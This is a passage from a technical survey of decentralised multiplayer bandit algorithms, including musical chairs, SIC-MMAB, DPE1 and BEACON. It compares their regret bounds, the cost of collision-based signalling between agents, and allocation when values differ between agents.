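The two methods divide the income differently. If the four best resources are worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, four rotating agents each average 0.75. Under ρRAND, one agent settles on the 0.9 resource and another on the 0.6 resource for the rest of the game, though each has the same chance of getting the best one. Liu and Zhao object that an agent plays the game only once, so equal chances do not give it an equal income.

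To bound the regret of ρRAND, number the resources from best to worst. Let $n_{jk}(T)$ be the number of rounds in which agent j uses resource k, and let $C(T)$ be the number of collisions on the N best resources, counting every agent involved. Then

$$R(T) \le \mu_1\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k>N}\mathbb{E}[n_{jk}(T)] + \mathbb{E}[C(T)]\Big).$$

The double sum is logarithmic for the same reason as with a single agent. The collisions are harder to control because they depend on all the agents' rankings at once. If every agent knew the true ranking, the agents would spread out after at most $\binom{2N-1}{N}-1$ rounds on average, whatever the horizon. In reality, as noted earlier, some agent has its ranking wrong in about log T rounds, and the agents may have to spread out again after each run of such rounds. This gives

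$$\mathbb{E}[C(T)] \le N\binom{2N-1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{rounds with a wrong ranking}],$$

which is again logarithmic.

However, the constant is very large. With four agents and nine resources worth 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, the bound is about 2.4 million times log T, which is more than the agents could lose in any game shorter than about 13 million rounds. Part of the excess comes from the binomial coefficient. The proof uses 1/35 as the chance that four agents land on four different resources, but the chance would be $4!/4^4$, or about 1/11, if all four drew independently. Anandkumar and colleagues left the bound out of their plots because it is so loose.

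### The price of estimating N

ρRAND needs N and nothing else. Its companion ρEST is the threshold method described earlier, in which agents raise their counts as collisions pile up. Let $\xi^*(T)$ be the largest threshold for any count up to N. If the thresholds for all counts above one grow faster than log T, then the theorem states that

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{R(T)}{\xi^*(T)} < \infty.$$

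Regret is therefore $O(f(T)\log T)$ for any function $f$ that tends to infinity, however slowly. The extra factor $f(T)$ comes entirely from the thresholds, which must grow faster than the roughly $\log T$ collisions that agents with the right count have. Agents whose count is too low keep colliding until they pass the threshold, and each of those collisions adds to the regret.

The proof supports a little less than this statement. It bounds the regret in games where no agent overcounts, and shows separately that the chance of an overcount goes to zero. But an overcount can add regret proportional to T. For expected regret to be of order f(T) log T, the chance of an overcount would have to shrink about as fast as f(T)(log T)/T, and the proof's bound on that chance shrinks more slowly than 1/f(T). The guarantee is better understood as holding with probability tending to one.

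ρEST needs the horizon instead of N. Anandkumar and colleagues left open whether agents that do not know N can achieve truly logarithmic regret.

### Backing off after collisions

Avner and Mannor (2014), in *Concurrent bandits and cognitive radio networks*, avoided counting the agents. In their algorithm, MEGA, an agent explores at random with a probability that falls as 1/t, and otherwise uses the resource with the best average among those it considers available. When agents collide, each persists with a probability that increases with how long it has held the resource. An agent that gives up treats the resource as taken for a random time of up to $t^\beta$ rounds.

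The choice of β involves a trade-off because long absences prevent collisions but can leave a good resource idle after every contender has given up on it. Collisions contribute regret of order $T^{1-\beta/2}$, and idle resources contribute regret of order $T^\beta$. The two are equal at β = 2/3, which gives a bound of $O(T^{2/3})$. Ignoring constants, this bound is 10,000 at a million rounds, compared with about 14 for log T.

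MEGA needs neither N nor the horizon, but it needs a lower bound on the gap between the values of resources N and N + 1, and it has four other parameters to tune. Avner and Mannor chose them by cross-validation, which an agent in a live network cannot do. They also ran their simulations with β = 0.8, for which their theorem guarantees only a $T^{0.8}$ regret bound.

Collisions under MEGA become rarer but never stop, as Rosenski and colleagues pointed out. Their own algorithm is meant to end them for good.

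### Musical chairs, step by step

The full algorithm of Rosenski and colleagues, also called musical chairs, puts a learning phase before the seating routine of that name.

1. For $T_0$ rounds, each agent picks uniformly at random among all K resources. It averages the rewards from its collision-free rounds and counts its collisions.
2. It ranks the resources by these averages and works out N from the share of its rounds that were free of collisions.
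3. It plays the seating routine on the N best resources and keeps its seat for the rest of the game.

Let Δ be the gap between the values of resources N and N + 1, and let ε be a number below Δ that the agents know in advance. The exploration time is

$$T_0 = \max\left\{\frac{16K}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{4K^2}{\delta},\;\; \frac{K^2}{0.02}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right\},$$

rounded up. (The published formula has a third term, which is always smaller than the first one here.) With probability at least 1 − δ, every agent then has a good enough ranking and the right count, and in that case the expected regret is at most

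$$N\,T_0 + 2e^2N^2.$$

The first term in $T_0$ is the time needed to learn the ranking, and the second is the time needed for counting. To rank the resources well enough, an agent needs its average for each resource to be within ε/2 of the true value. By Hoeffding's inequality, $(2/\varepsilon^2)\ln(4K^2/\delta)$ samples of each resource are enough for all agents and all resources at once. An agent choosing at random gets a collision-free sample of a given resource in at least one round out of 4K on average, so it may need 4K rounds per sample. The proof doubles the total to allow for an agent getting fewer samples than average, which produces the factor of 16.

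The seating phase adds at most $2eN^2$ to the group's expected regret. While an agent has no seat, at most N − 1 of the N best resources are occupied, so at least one is free. The agent picks that one with probability 1/N, and the other unseated agents all miss it with probability at least 1/e. The agent therefore finds a seat with probability at least 1/(eN) in each round, and waits at most eN rounds on average. While it waits, the group loses at most 2 in reward per round, counting the agent's own reward and that of a seated agent it may hit. Summing over the N agents gives the bound. Rosenski and colleagues have $e^2$ in place of e because their proof also covers latecomers.

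Once an agent has a place, it ignores later collisions. Boursier and Perchet note that this makes the routine faster than redrawing after every collision, as agents do under ρRAND, where an agent without a place can also dislodge a settled one.

With ten resources, four agents, ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence, $T_0$ is about 170,000 rounds and the regret bound is about 678,000. The seating phase contributes only 236 to the bound.

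### Constant regret with high probability, logarithmic regret in expectation

The bound $NT_0 + 2e^2N^2$ does not contain T, and Rosenski and colleagues accordingly describe their regret as constant with high probability. This looks better than the logarithmic lower bound allows, but that bound concerns expected regret over all games. Theirs leaves out the games in which learning fails, and the agents then stay on the wrong resources until the end. Such a failure can cost up to N per round, so expected regret is at most

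$$N\,T_0 + 2e^2N^2 + \delta NT.$$

If δ stays fixed, the last term grows linearly in T. The agents can keep that term bounded by setting δ = 1/T, which reduces it to N. But δ also appears inside the logarithms in $T_0$, so the exploration time then contains $\ln(4K^2T)$ and regret grows logarithmically. Besson and Kaufmann (2017), in *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited*, make the same point by putting "constant" in quotation marks and giving its order as log(1/δ).

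The table shows the bound on expected regret for the same example, with ten resources, four agents and ε = 0.1.

| Rounds (T) | δ = 0.01 | δ = 1/T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.72 million | 1.27 million |
| 100 million | 4.7 million | 1.56 million |
| 10 billion | 401 million | 1.86 million |

In the shortest game, the fixed failure probability gives the smaller regret bound, because guarding against a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure adds more regret than that chance does. When learning the ranking takes longer than counting the players, the failure probability δ that minimises the bound is $16K/(\varepsilon^2T)$. This still shrinks as 1/T, but with a much larger constant, and is 0.016 at a million rounds.

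Anandkumar and colleagues left open whether logarithmic expected regret requires knowing N. Musical chairs with δ of order 1/T shows that it does not, at least for agents that know a lower bound on the gap.

The agents now need the horizon to set δ. If they don't know it, they can guess it and restart, as under ρEST, squaring the guess each time. Each restart adds an exploration phase whose length is logarithmic in the guess. Squaring the guess doubles its logarithm, so the last few phases account for most of the regret, and the total stays logarithmic. Doubling the guess instead would lead to about log T restarts, and regret would grow as $(\log T)^2$.

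### Why the agents need a bound on the gap

Musical chairs fixes its exploration time before the agents see any rewards. If ε is too small, they explore for longer than necessary, since halving ε quadruples $T_0$. If ε is larger than the true gap, the agents may disagree about which resources are the N best. One agent can then settle on resource N and another on N + 1 while a better resource stays empty for the rest of the game. Regret is then linear, even though every agent has counted the agents correctly and nobody collides.

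In *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information*, each agent explores until it finds a gap in its own averages, then continues its random play long enough for all the others to find it too. If agents stopped exploring as soon as they found the gap, they would stop at different times, and an agent that settled on one option early would change the collision rates that the others were still measuring.

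### MCTopM

Besson and Kaufmann's algorithm, MCTopM, needs no gap bound but again requires a known N. It combines the scores of ρRAND with the seats of musical chairs. Each agent keeps a current list of the N resources with the highest scores and plays one of them. After a round without a collision, the agent marks its resource as its seat and ignores later collisions there. It gives up the seat only when the resource drops out of its list. If an agent without a seat collides, it draws another resource from the list.

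When a seat drops out of the list, the agent chooses its next resource only among those whose score in the previous round was no higher than the old seat's. The agent therefore changes seats only after two scores have crossed, which Besson and Kaufmann show happens only about log T times. Since an agent looks for a seat only at the start and after such a change, collisions and regret also grow logarithmically.

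Their bound on the number of collisions contains the factor $N^2(2N+1)$, while the bound for ρRAND contains $N\binom{2N-1}{N}$. For 12 agents, these factors are 3,600 and about 16 million. They multiply different sums over the gaps, so their ratio only roughly indicates how the bounds compare, but the binomial coefficient grows exponentially with N, while the new factor grows cubically.

Besson and Kaufmann also simulated six agents on nine resources for 5,000 rounds, with 500 randomly drawn sets of values. Of the algorithms in that test, MCTopM had the lowest regret in most cases and ρRAND the highest. They found that MEGA and musical chairs were hard to tune and did worse than ρRAND. They left open whether an equally simple algorithm could do as well as MCTopM without being given N.

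### The trekking bound

Trekking, in which agents climb towards better resources until they collide, needs no count at any stage. Hanawal and Darak prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected regret is at most

$$N\left(T_{\text{seat}} + \Big(1-\frac NK\Big)T_{\text{hop}} + T_{\text{climb}}\right).$$

Here $T_{\text{seat}}$, roughly $4K\ln(2K/\delta)$, covers the search for separate resources at the start, and $T_{\text{climb}}$ is the bound on the climb given earlier. In between, the agents hop for

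$$T_{\text{hop}} = \frac{2K}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{4K^2}{\delta}$$

rounds. As with musical chairs, the bound is constant for a fixed δ and becomes logarithmic in expectation when δ is 1/T.

The hopping phase contributes most of the regret bound, and it is one eighth as long as the exploration phase of musical chairs. Agents don't collide while hopping, so every round yields a sample, which shortens the phase by a factor of four. A tighter calculation gives the other factor of two. The agents also lose less per round while they hop, because they always occupy N different resources and on average a share N/K of these are among the N best. This explains the factor 1 − N/K. With ten resources, four agents, ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence, the bound is about 52,000, compared with 678,000 for musical chairs.

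Trekking also needs a lower bound on the gap. The only gap in the theorem is the one between resources N and N + 1, but agents climb by comparing neighbouring ranks, so they should also agree on the order of the top N resources. The learning phase does not ensure this if two of those resources differ by less than ε. For games in which agents come and go, Hanawal and Darak require ε to be smaller than the difference between any two neighbouring resources, which is also the safer assumption here.

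The simulations they used to count collisions also measured regret. The ten resources were worth 0.22 to 0.85 in steps of 0.07, and there were three, five or nine agents. Each game lasted 10,000 rounds, with the first 3,000 for learning, and they repeated each setting 50 times. The regret of musical chairs rose with the number of agents, while that of trekking was highest with five. A direct calculation of the expected loss during the learning rounds reproduces this pattern, if we ignore the short time trekking agents take to find separate resources.

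| Agents (N) | Musical chairs | Trekking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,120 | 2,205 |
| 5 | 5,385 | 2,625 |
| 9 | 9,172 | 945 |

Nine agents that choose at random collide in 57% of their rounds, while nine that hop in sequence never collide and leave only one resource empty at a time, so they lose little reward. When Hanawal and Darak instead gave each algorithm enough time to sample every resource about 200 times, musical chairs needed 6,200 rounds of learning and trekking needed 2,000, and the difference in regret widened.

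Neither theorem covers these games, though. For a gap of 0.07 and 99% confidence, the formulas require about 346,000 learning rounds for musical chairs and 44,000 for trekking, and both exceed the total number of rounds in the game.

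## Can agents that signal by colliding match a central planner?

In the collision model with homogeneous values, agents can match a central planner if they share a clock and observe their collisions, because they can then send each other messages by colliding on purpose. In the limit of long games, the best algorithm of this kind has the same regret as a planner who controls every agent, including the constant in front of log T, and it doesn't require N as an input.

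The algorithms described so far use collisions only to count the agents and keep them on separate resources. Each agent estimates every resource from its own samples, so the group runs the same experiments N times for N agents, whereas a central planner would pool the results.

### What a central planner loses

A planner sees every reward and places every agent, so it never causes a collision. It still has to find out which N resources are best. Anantharam, Varaiya and Walrand worked out the unavoidable loss in 1987, long before anyone studied the decentralised problem. Boursier and Perchet restate their result in their survey. Number the resources from best to worst, and suppose that rewards are 0 or 1 and that no two values are equal. If an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than any power of T whatever the values are, then

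$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R(T)}{\log T}\;\ge\;\sum_{k>N}\frac{\mu_N-\mu_k}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_k,\mu_N)},$$

where

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The quantity kl(p, q) measures how quickly observations of a resource worth p rule out that it is worth q. After s tries, a resource worth q looks like one worth p with probability roughly $e^{-s\,\mathrm{kl}(p,q)}$. The planner has to keep the chance of wrongly dismissing a good resource near 1/T, so it must try resource k about $\log T/\mathrm{kl}(\mu_k,\mu_N)$ times. The comparison is with resource N because k would replace it. Each try loses $\mu_N-\mu_k$, since the planner can move one agent from resource N to k and leave the others where they are.

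Suppose three agents face five resources worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The planner must try the fourth resource about 44 log T times and the fifth about 3 log T times. Each try loses 0.1 on the fourth and 0.4 on the fifth, so the regret is 4.4 log T + 1.2 log T = 5.6 log T, or about 77 in a million rounds. Most of this regret comes from the fourth resource, which is only slightly worse than the third. Because kl(p, q) is at least $2(p-q)^2$, each term in the sum is at most $1/(2(\mu_N-\mu_k))$. Papers therefore often shorten the bound to a sum of $\log T/(\mu_N-\mu_k)$, ignoring constants.

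No decentralised algorithm can beat this bound, because a planner could simulate all the agents.

### Why decentralisation seemed to cost a factor of N

If agents cannot exchange messages, it seems that each must try every inferior resource often enough to rule it out for itself. Liu and Zhao's lower bound, which rests on this reasoning, is 8.0 log T in the example. Besson and Kaufmann raised it to exactly N times the planner's bound, or 16.8 log T. They called N the "price of decentralized learning", but suspected that the true factor might be higher because their bound assumed no loss from collisions.

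Their proof compares two possible worlds. In one, resource k is inferior. In the other, it is worth slightly more than resource N, and everything else is the same. An agent must rarely use k in the first world and often in the second, so what it observes has to distinguish the two. Boursier, Kaufmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Practical Algorithm for Multiplayer Bandits when Arm Means Vary Among Players*, set out what this requires. For agent j and large T, it is roughly

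$$\mathbb{E}[n_{jk}(T)]\;\mathrm{kl}(\mu_k,\mu_N)+I_j(T)\;\ge\;\log T,$$

where $n_{jk}(T)$ is the number of rounds in which agent j uses resource k, and $I_j(T)$ is the information about k that the agent gets from its collisions. Besson and Kaufmann had taken $I_j(T)$ to be zero for every algorithm. In that case each agent does need $\log T/\mathrm{kl}(\mu_k,\mu_N)$ tries of its own, and the factor of N follows. But if other agents collide with agent j in a pattern that depends on what they have seen of resource k, then $I_j(T)$ can supply most of the required log T, and agent j hardly needs to try k at all.

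Boursier and Perchet point out a related flaw in Liu and Zhao's proof. The proof assumes that agents do best when they never collide, which is true only if the information an agent gains from a collision is never worth more than the reward lost in it.

Boursier and colleagues prove that the N-fold bound still holds for algorithms whose $I_j(T)$ grows more slowly than log T. An agent that ignores its collisions altogether therefore incurs the full factor of N. Boursier and Perchet later achieved that factor with an algorithm for agents that know N and have labels from the start.

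### SIC-MMAB phase by phase

SIC-MMAB, which an earlier section introduced for its counting routine, refuted the N-fold bound. SIC stands for "synchronisation involves communication". The agents know K and the horizon T but not N, and they have collision information.

During initialisation, the agents find separate resources and then hop past each other, which lets each agent learn the number of agents, N, and its own rank from 1 to N. These ranks later determine who sends, who receives and in what order.

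During exploration, the agents rotate through all the resources still under consideration, each starting at a different one, so they never collide. Each agent tries each resource once in the first exploration phase, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on. After $n$ phases it has tried each resource $2^n-1$ times.

**Communication.** After each exploration phase, every agent sends every other agent its total reward from each resource. Everyone then holds the same pooled figures.

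Each agent computes the pooled average reward for every resource and adds a margin on either side to form an interval. With 0/1 rewards the margin is $\sqrt{2\log T/s}$, where s is the pooled number of tries. When K′ resources are still under consideration and N′ agents are still exploring, the agents accept a resource once its interval lies entirely above those of at least K′ − N′ others. They reject it once the intervals of at least N′ others lie entirely above its own. One agent moves to each accepted resource and stays there for the rest of the game. The other agents continue with the remaining resources.

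In the example with three agents and five resources, the agents have pooled 765 tries of each resource after eight phases. For a million rounds, the margin is then 0.19. If the averages are close to the true values, the interval around 0.3 for the worst resource lies below those of the three best, and the agents reject it. An agent relying on its own 255 tries would have a margin of 0.33 and could not yet reject it. Choosing between the resources worth 0.7 and 0.6 takes much longer, because the margin has to shrink to 0.05, which requires about 11,000 pooled tries of each.

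### Sending a number by colliding

During the communication phase, each agent has a home resource set by its rank. To send a 1, the sender plays the receiver's home resource and causes a collision, and to send a 0, it stays on its own. All other agents stay on their home resources.

Suppose that after four exploration phases the agent with rank 1 has earned a total of 11 from some resource and reports this to the agent with rank 3. The rank-1 agent has tried the resource 15 times, so the total is between 0 and 15 and fits in four bits. In binary, 11 is 1011, and the agent sends the lowest bit first.

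| Round | Bit | Sender plays | Receiver plays | Collision | Receiver's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | resource 3 | resource 3 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | resource 3 | resource 3 | yes | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 3 | 0 | resource 1 | resource 3 | no | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | resource 3 | resource 3 | yes | 3 + 8 = 11 |

Every message after n phases takes n rounds, even if the number would fit into fewer, so that all agents know when the next message begins. If rewards are not whole numbers, the agent rounds its total up or down at random so that the result is correct on average. A total of 10.6 becomes 11 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. The agent also uses the rounded figure in its own calculations, since otherwise the agents could disagree about which resources to reject.

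After 12 phases, an agent can report the result of 4,095 tries in a message of only 12 rounds. But each of the N agents reports on every resource to the N − 1 others, so three agents with five resources send 30 messages per phase. During the first eight phases, the agents spend 1,080 rounds sending messages and 1,275 exploring. Exploration then quickly takes up a larger share of the rounds, because each new phase doubles the exploration but adds only one round to each message.

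### The regret bound, term by term

Boursier and Perchet prove that the regret of SIC-MMAB is at most

$$c_1\sum_{k>N}\min\left\{\frac{\log T}{\mu_N-\mu_k},\sqrt{T\log T}\right\}+c_2\,KN\log T+c_3\,KN^3\log^2\!\left(\min\left\{\frac{\log T}{\Delta^2},T\right\}\right),$$

where Δ is the gap $\mu_N-\mu_{N+1}$ and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are fixed constants.

The sum is the loss from exploration. It has the form of the planner's bound and contains no factor of N, because the agents share the necessary tries. It also grows only as 1/gap, while the bound for musical chairs grows as 1/gap². The next term comes from the initialisation, which lasts about K log T rounds, in each of which the agents can lose up to N.

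The last term is the loss from communication. The agents need about $\log(\log T/\Delta^2)$ phases to settle the closest comparison, and messages get one round longer each phase, so the total length of one agent's reports grows as the square of the number of phases. The agents send about $KN^2$ messages per phase and can lose up to $N$ in each round, which gives the factor $KN^3$.

The following table shows the three terms for ten resources and four agents, with the constants set to 1 and all six inferior resources 0.1 below the fourth-best.

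| Source of regret | T = 10⁶ | T = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 829 | 1,658 |
| Initialisation | 553 | 1,105 |
| Communication | 33,463 | 40,186 |

The communication term barely grows with T and is negligible in the limit, but with these constants the other two terms together overtake it only when T is about $10^{356}$. Boursier and Perchet acknowledge that $N^3$ can easily exceed log T in large networks, and that regret from communication would then dominate. They also simulated the algorithm against MCTopM, which has to know N, and found that the algorithm's regret rose less than MCTopM's as the gap shrank.

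### One agent explores for everybody

Much of this communication is redundant. If the agent with rank 1 acts as leader, collects all the reports and announces the decisions, the others need to send each figure only once. With four agents, the number of reports per resource falls from 12 to three.

DPE1, short for "decentralized parsimonious exploration", does not use the reports. Only the leader explores. The followers use the N resources that the leader currently considers best, and the leader sends a message only when that set changes. *Optimal Algorithms for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Proutiere and colleagues, 2020) presented DPE1 as simpler than SIC-MMAB, with a better guarantee. An earlier version, DPE, appeared in *An Optimal Algorithm for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019).

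A single explorer is enough because the planner's bound depends on how often agents try each inferior resource, not on which agent does so. In the earlier example, the leader would have to try the fourth resource about 612 times in a million rounds and the fifth about 41 times. If each of these tries replaces a use of resource N, the loss equals the planner's.

What remains is the loss from getting organised and from announcing changes, and neither grows with T. According to the survey by Boursier and Perchet, the initialisation takes on the order of $K^2N$ rounds, and the leader's set changes at most on the order of $K^{3/2}N^2/\Delta^2$ times. As long as resources N and N + 1 differ in value, DPE1 therefore satisfies

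$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{R(T)}{\log T}\;\le\;\sum_{k>N}\frac{\mu_N-\mu_k}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_k,\mu_N)}.$$

This is the planner's lower bound with the inequality reversed, so to leading order decentralisation costs nothing.

The terms that do not grow with T can still be large. With ten resources, four agents and a gap of 0.1, the bound on the number of changes is about 51,000, ignoring constants, while a planner's regret over a million rounds is well under a thousand. Also ignoring constants, the new initialisation takes 400 rounds, more than the 159 that SIC-MMAB needs for a million-round game. The theorem describes the limit and does not give a horizon at which the agents come close to it.

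### When a resource is worth different amounts to different agents

With heterogeneous values, the agents have to find the best way of pairing agents with resources, which is known as a matching problem. One of the test cases of Boursier and colleagues has three agents and three resources with these values:

| | Resource 1 | Resource 2 | Resource 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
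| Agent 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

All three agents like resource 3 best. In the best allocation, agent 1 gets resource 3, agent 2 gets resource 2 and agent 3 gets resource 1, for a welfare of 1.55. The next-best allocation has a welfare of 1.20, so the gap Δ, here the difference between the two, is 0.35.

In early algorithms for this problem, agents proposed swaps until no two agents could agree on one. That can leave them in a very poor allocation. Suppose agent A gets 0.05 from resource 1 and 1 from resource 2, while agent B gets nothing from resource 1 and 0.05 from resource 2. If A is on resource 1 and B is on resource 2, B refuses to swap, and together they earn 0.1 when they could earn 1. Knowing each other's order of preference doesn't help, because the agents need to exchange numbers to compare how much each would gain or lose.

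If the agents know the gap Δ, they can use a simple method that the survey credits to Magesh and Veeravalli. Each agent estimates each of its values to within Δ/(2N) and sends the estimates to the others by colliding. They all then compute the best allocation and keep to it. An allocation's welfare is a sum of N values, so its estimate is off by at most Δ/2, and the best allocation still has the highest estimated welfare. But the agents rarely know the gap, and this precision takes on the order of $N^2\log T/\Delta^2$ tries per value, even for values that obviously don't matter.

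### Eliminating pairs

M-ETC-Elim, an algorithm by Boursier and colleagues, removes the need to know the gap. It starts with the initialisation of SIC-MMAB, so the agents do not need to know N either. The agent with rank 1 becomes the leader.

The leader keeps a list of agent-resource pairs. It tracks pairs rather than resources because a resource that is bad for one agent may be good for another. Four agents and ten resources give only 40 pairs but 5,040 allocations, which are too many to test individually. In each epoch, the leader uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard and efficient method, to find the best allocation containing each pair still on the list, based on the current estimates. It deletes a pair if that allocation is clearly worse than the best allocation overall. The agents then play the allocations found for the remaining pairs and send the leader their new averages.

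In the example above, assigning agent 2 to resource 3 loses the most welfare. Resource 3 is agent 2's favourite, but the best allocation that contains this pair has a welfare of only 0.75. When only one allocation is left, the agents play it for the rest of the game.

If the best allocation is unique, regret is $O(N^3K\log T/\Delta)$. If two allocations tie for best, the list never shrinks to one, and the agents go on exploring and reporting. Exploring the tied allocations adds no regret, but reporting does. The number of epochs and the length of each message both grow as $\log T$, so the regret from communication grows as $(\log T)^2$.

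The agents can slow this down by playing each allocation $2^{p^c}$ times in epoch p, for some whole number c. With a larger c there are fewer epochs, and the regret bound becomes

$$O\left(NK\left(\frac{N^2\log T}{\Delta}\right)^{1+1/c}\right).$$

The power of log T can thus be arbitrarily close to 1. This is mostly of theoretical interest, as Boursier and colleagues say. Their theorem applies from a horizon of 252 rounds when c = 1, but for c = 2 the horizon must exceed e to the power of a trillion trillion. They also suggest avoiding ties by having each agent add a tiny random bias to its observations. That makes the best allocation unique, but the gap can then be as small as the bias, and the bound grows as the gap shrinks.

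### BEACON

Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits*, removed the problem with ties and a factor of N. In their algorithm, BEACON, the leader gives each pair an optimistic score, as UCB1 does for single resources, and picks the allocation with the highest total, without eliminating any. The agents then play that allocation for a batch of about as many rounds as they have already spent on its least-tested pair. Because the batches keep getting longer, there are only about log T of them. Ties do no harm because the agents never have to decide between equally good allocations.

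To keep the total regret logarithmic, the loss from messages must average no more than a fixed amount per batch. Sending a full average would take more rounds as that average became more precise. BEACON's agents therefore send a new average only when the number of tries behind it has doubled, and then send only the difference from the last one, without its leading zeros.

For example, an agent with 4,096 tries of a resource rounds its average to seven bits, or multiples of 1/128. If the last average it sent was 80/128 and the new one is 82/128, the difference in binary is 0000010, and the agent sends only "10". An average of $2^p$ rewards between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most $2^{-(1+p/2)}$, and the agent rounds it to 1 + p/2 bits, so one unit of rounding is about as large as the typical error. Two successive averages therefore usually differ by only a few units, which keeps the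 messages short however many tries there have been. The agents need an extra signalling step because the leader can't know the length of a message in advance.

The table lists the results alongside the planner's lower bounds, as Shi and colleagues cite them. BEACON's logarithmic bound omits factors of log K. The gap-free bound for M-ETC-Elim applies to c = 1.

| | Needs to know | Regret, ignoring constants | Gap-free regret |
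|---|---|---|---|
| M-ETC-Elim, unique best allocation | T | $N^3K\log T/\Delta$ | $N^{3/2}\sqrt{KT\log T}$ |
| M-ETC-Elim, ties | T | $NK(N^2\log T/\Delta)^{1+1/c}$ | $N^{3/2}\sqrt{KT\log T}$ |
| BEACON | – | $N^2K\log T/\Delta$ | $N\sqrt{KT\log T}$ |
| Planner (lower bound) | – | $N^2K\log T/\Delta$ | $N\sqrt{KT}$ |

BEACON matches the planner in how regret depends on N, K, T and the gap, but unlike DPE1 it does not match the exact constant. This comparison allows any correlation between the rewards of different pairs. If the rewards are independent, a planner can do better. The survey lists centralised algorithms whose regret is then of order $NK\log^2 N\,\log T/\Delta$, which is well below BEACON's bound for large N.

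Shi and colleagues ran BEACON on 100 random sets of values with five agents, five resources and a million rounds. BEACON's average regret was about a sixth of M-ETC-Elim's. Game of Thrones, an algorithm in which agents find the best allocation through random moves instead of messages, had more than 100 times BEACON's regret in their tests. In several other tests, BEACON performed nearly as well as a central planner that used the same kind of optimistic scores.

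The same method works for other common goals, such as maximising the reward of the agent that earns least, and regret remains logarithmic under mild conditions. The leader then has to solve a different optimisation problem before each batch, and for some goals that problem is NP-hard. Shi and colleagues concede that even the ordinary matching problem may require more computation than a small radio device can handle when N and K are large.

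### Communication under another name

Agents that signal by colliding are exchanging messages, which the problem was supposed to rule out. Boursier and Perchet raised this objection themselves in the paper that introduced SIC-MMAB. They describe their protocol as "hacking" the standard model and conclude that assuming a common clock is basically equivalent to allowing communication. They think researchers should either let the agents communicate openly or stop assuming that they are synchronous.

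A timing error of one round can corrupt the message in the earlier table. The sender transmits 1, 1, 0, 1 for the number 11. A receiver that starts listening one round late receives 1, 0, 1 and then the first bit of whatever follows, so it records 5 or 13, which changes the average from 0.73 to 0.33 or 0.87. The receiver may then reject a resource that the others accept, after which the agents no longer agree on which resources to rotate through or how long the next phase lasts.

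Lost bits are a smaller problem. Boursier and colleagues note that agents could send each bit several times if the channel is unreliable, although they did not study this. Repetition does not help agents whose clocks are not synchronised. If agents are not told when they collide, sending even one bit takes on the order of log T rounds.

In their survey, Boursier and Perchet take the criticism further. They argue that algorithms with excellent guarantees work badly in real radio networks, which suggests that the model is too simple. One reason may be that theorists let T grow while N and K stay fixed, whereas real networks have many devices and channels. Shi and colleagues are more comfortable with signalling, and point out that wireless engineers have long used techniques similar to their difference coding.

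The objection concerns the model's realism and doesn't affect the theorems. Any proof that decentralisation increases regret in the collision model must rule out either a common clock or the use of collisions as information. Boursier and Perchet studied that harder case in the same paper, with agents that start at different times and see only their own rewards. Regret was still logarithmic, but its dependence on the gap Δ went back from 1/Δ to 1/Δ².

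## What if agents split a crowded resource instead of losing everything?

In the sharing model, regret can still grow polylogarithmically when agents outnumber the resources and value them differently. Leshem and colleagues prove a bound of $O((\log T)^{3+\delta})$, where δ is a small positive number, for agents that see only their own noisy rewards. The agents estimate N themselves, but they need an upper bound on N from the start. They also need a parameter ε, and the theorem does not specify how to set it.

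The methods of the collision model don't carry over easily. There are $K^N$ possible allocations, and the best one may not be an equilibrium, as in the example with two servers. Signalling is also slow, because a new arrival on a crowded resource barely changes each agent's share. If ten agents share a resource worth μ, an eleventh lowers each share by only μ/110. The algorithms below therefore use a trial-and-error rule from game theory that tends towards allocations with high welfare, instead of having agents send each other numbers.

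### The content/discontent rule

Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, had wind farms in mind, where each turbine disturbs the wind that reaches the others in ways engineers cannot model well. In their rule, each agent remembers a benchmark resource and a benchmark payoff, and is in one of two moods, content or discontent. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The rule has two parameters, a small ε and a constant c greater than N. In each round:

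1. A content agent repeats its benchmark resource with probability $1-\varepsilon^c$ and otherwise tries another at random. A discontent agent picks at random among all resources.
2. If a content agent repeats its resource and receives its benchmark payoff again, nothing changes.
3. In all other cases, the agent takes its latest resource and payoff u as its new benchmarks. It becomes content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$ and discontent otherwise.

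With ε = 0.01, a payoff of 0.9 makes an agent content 63% of the time, while a payoff of 0.25 does so only 3% of the time.

Suppose all agents are discontent and happen to choose the allocation a, which gives agent j the payoff $u_j$. They all become content at once with probability

$$\prod_{j=1}^{N}\varepsilon^{1-u_j}=\varepsilon^{N-W(a)}.$$

The exponents add, so this probability depends only on the welfare W(a), even though no agent knows what the others receive. Once everyone is content, the allocation lasts until somebody experiments, which happens with probability about $N\varepsilon^c$ per round regardless of welfare. Agents therefore settle into high-welfare allocations more easily than low-welfare ones, but leave both at about the same rate. In the long run, they spend about $\varepsilon^{-(W(a)-W(b))}$ times as long in allocation a as in b, ignoring constants, so as ε shrinks they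 spend nearly all their time in the allocation with the highest welfare.

Marden and colleagues prove this by giving each transition a resistance, which is r if its probability shrinks like $\varepsilon^r$. Entering allocation a from general discontent has resistance N − W(a), and returning to general discontent has resistance c. For each state, they find the set of transitions with the lowest total resistance that leads there from every other state. If there are m states in which all agents are content, this total is

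$$c(m-1)+N-W(a)$$

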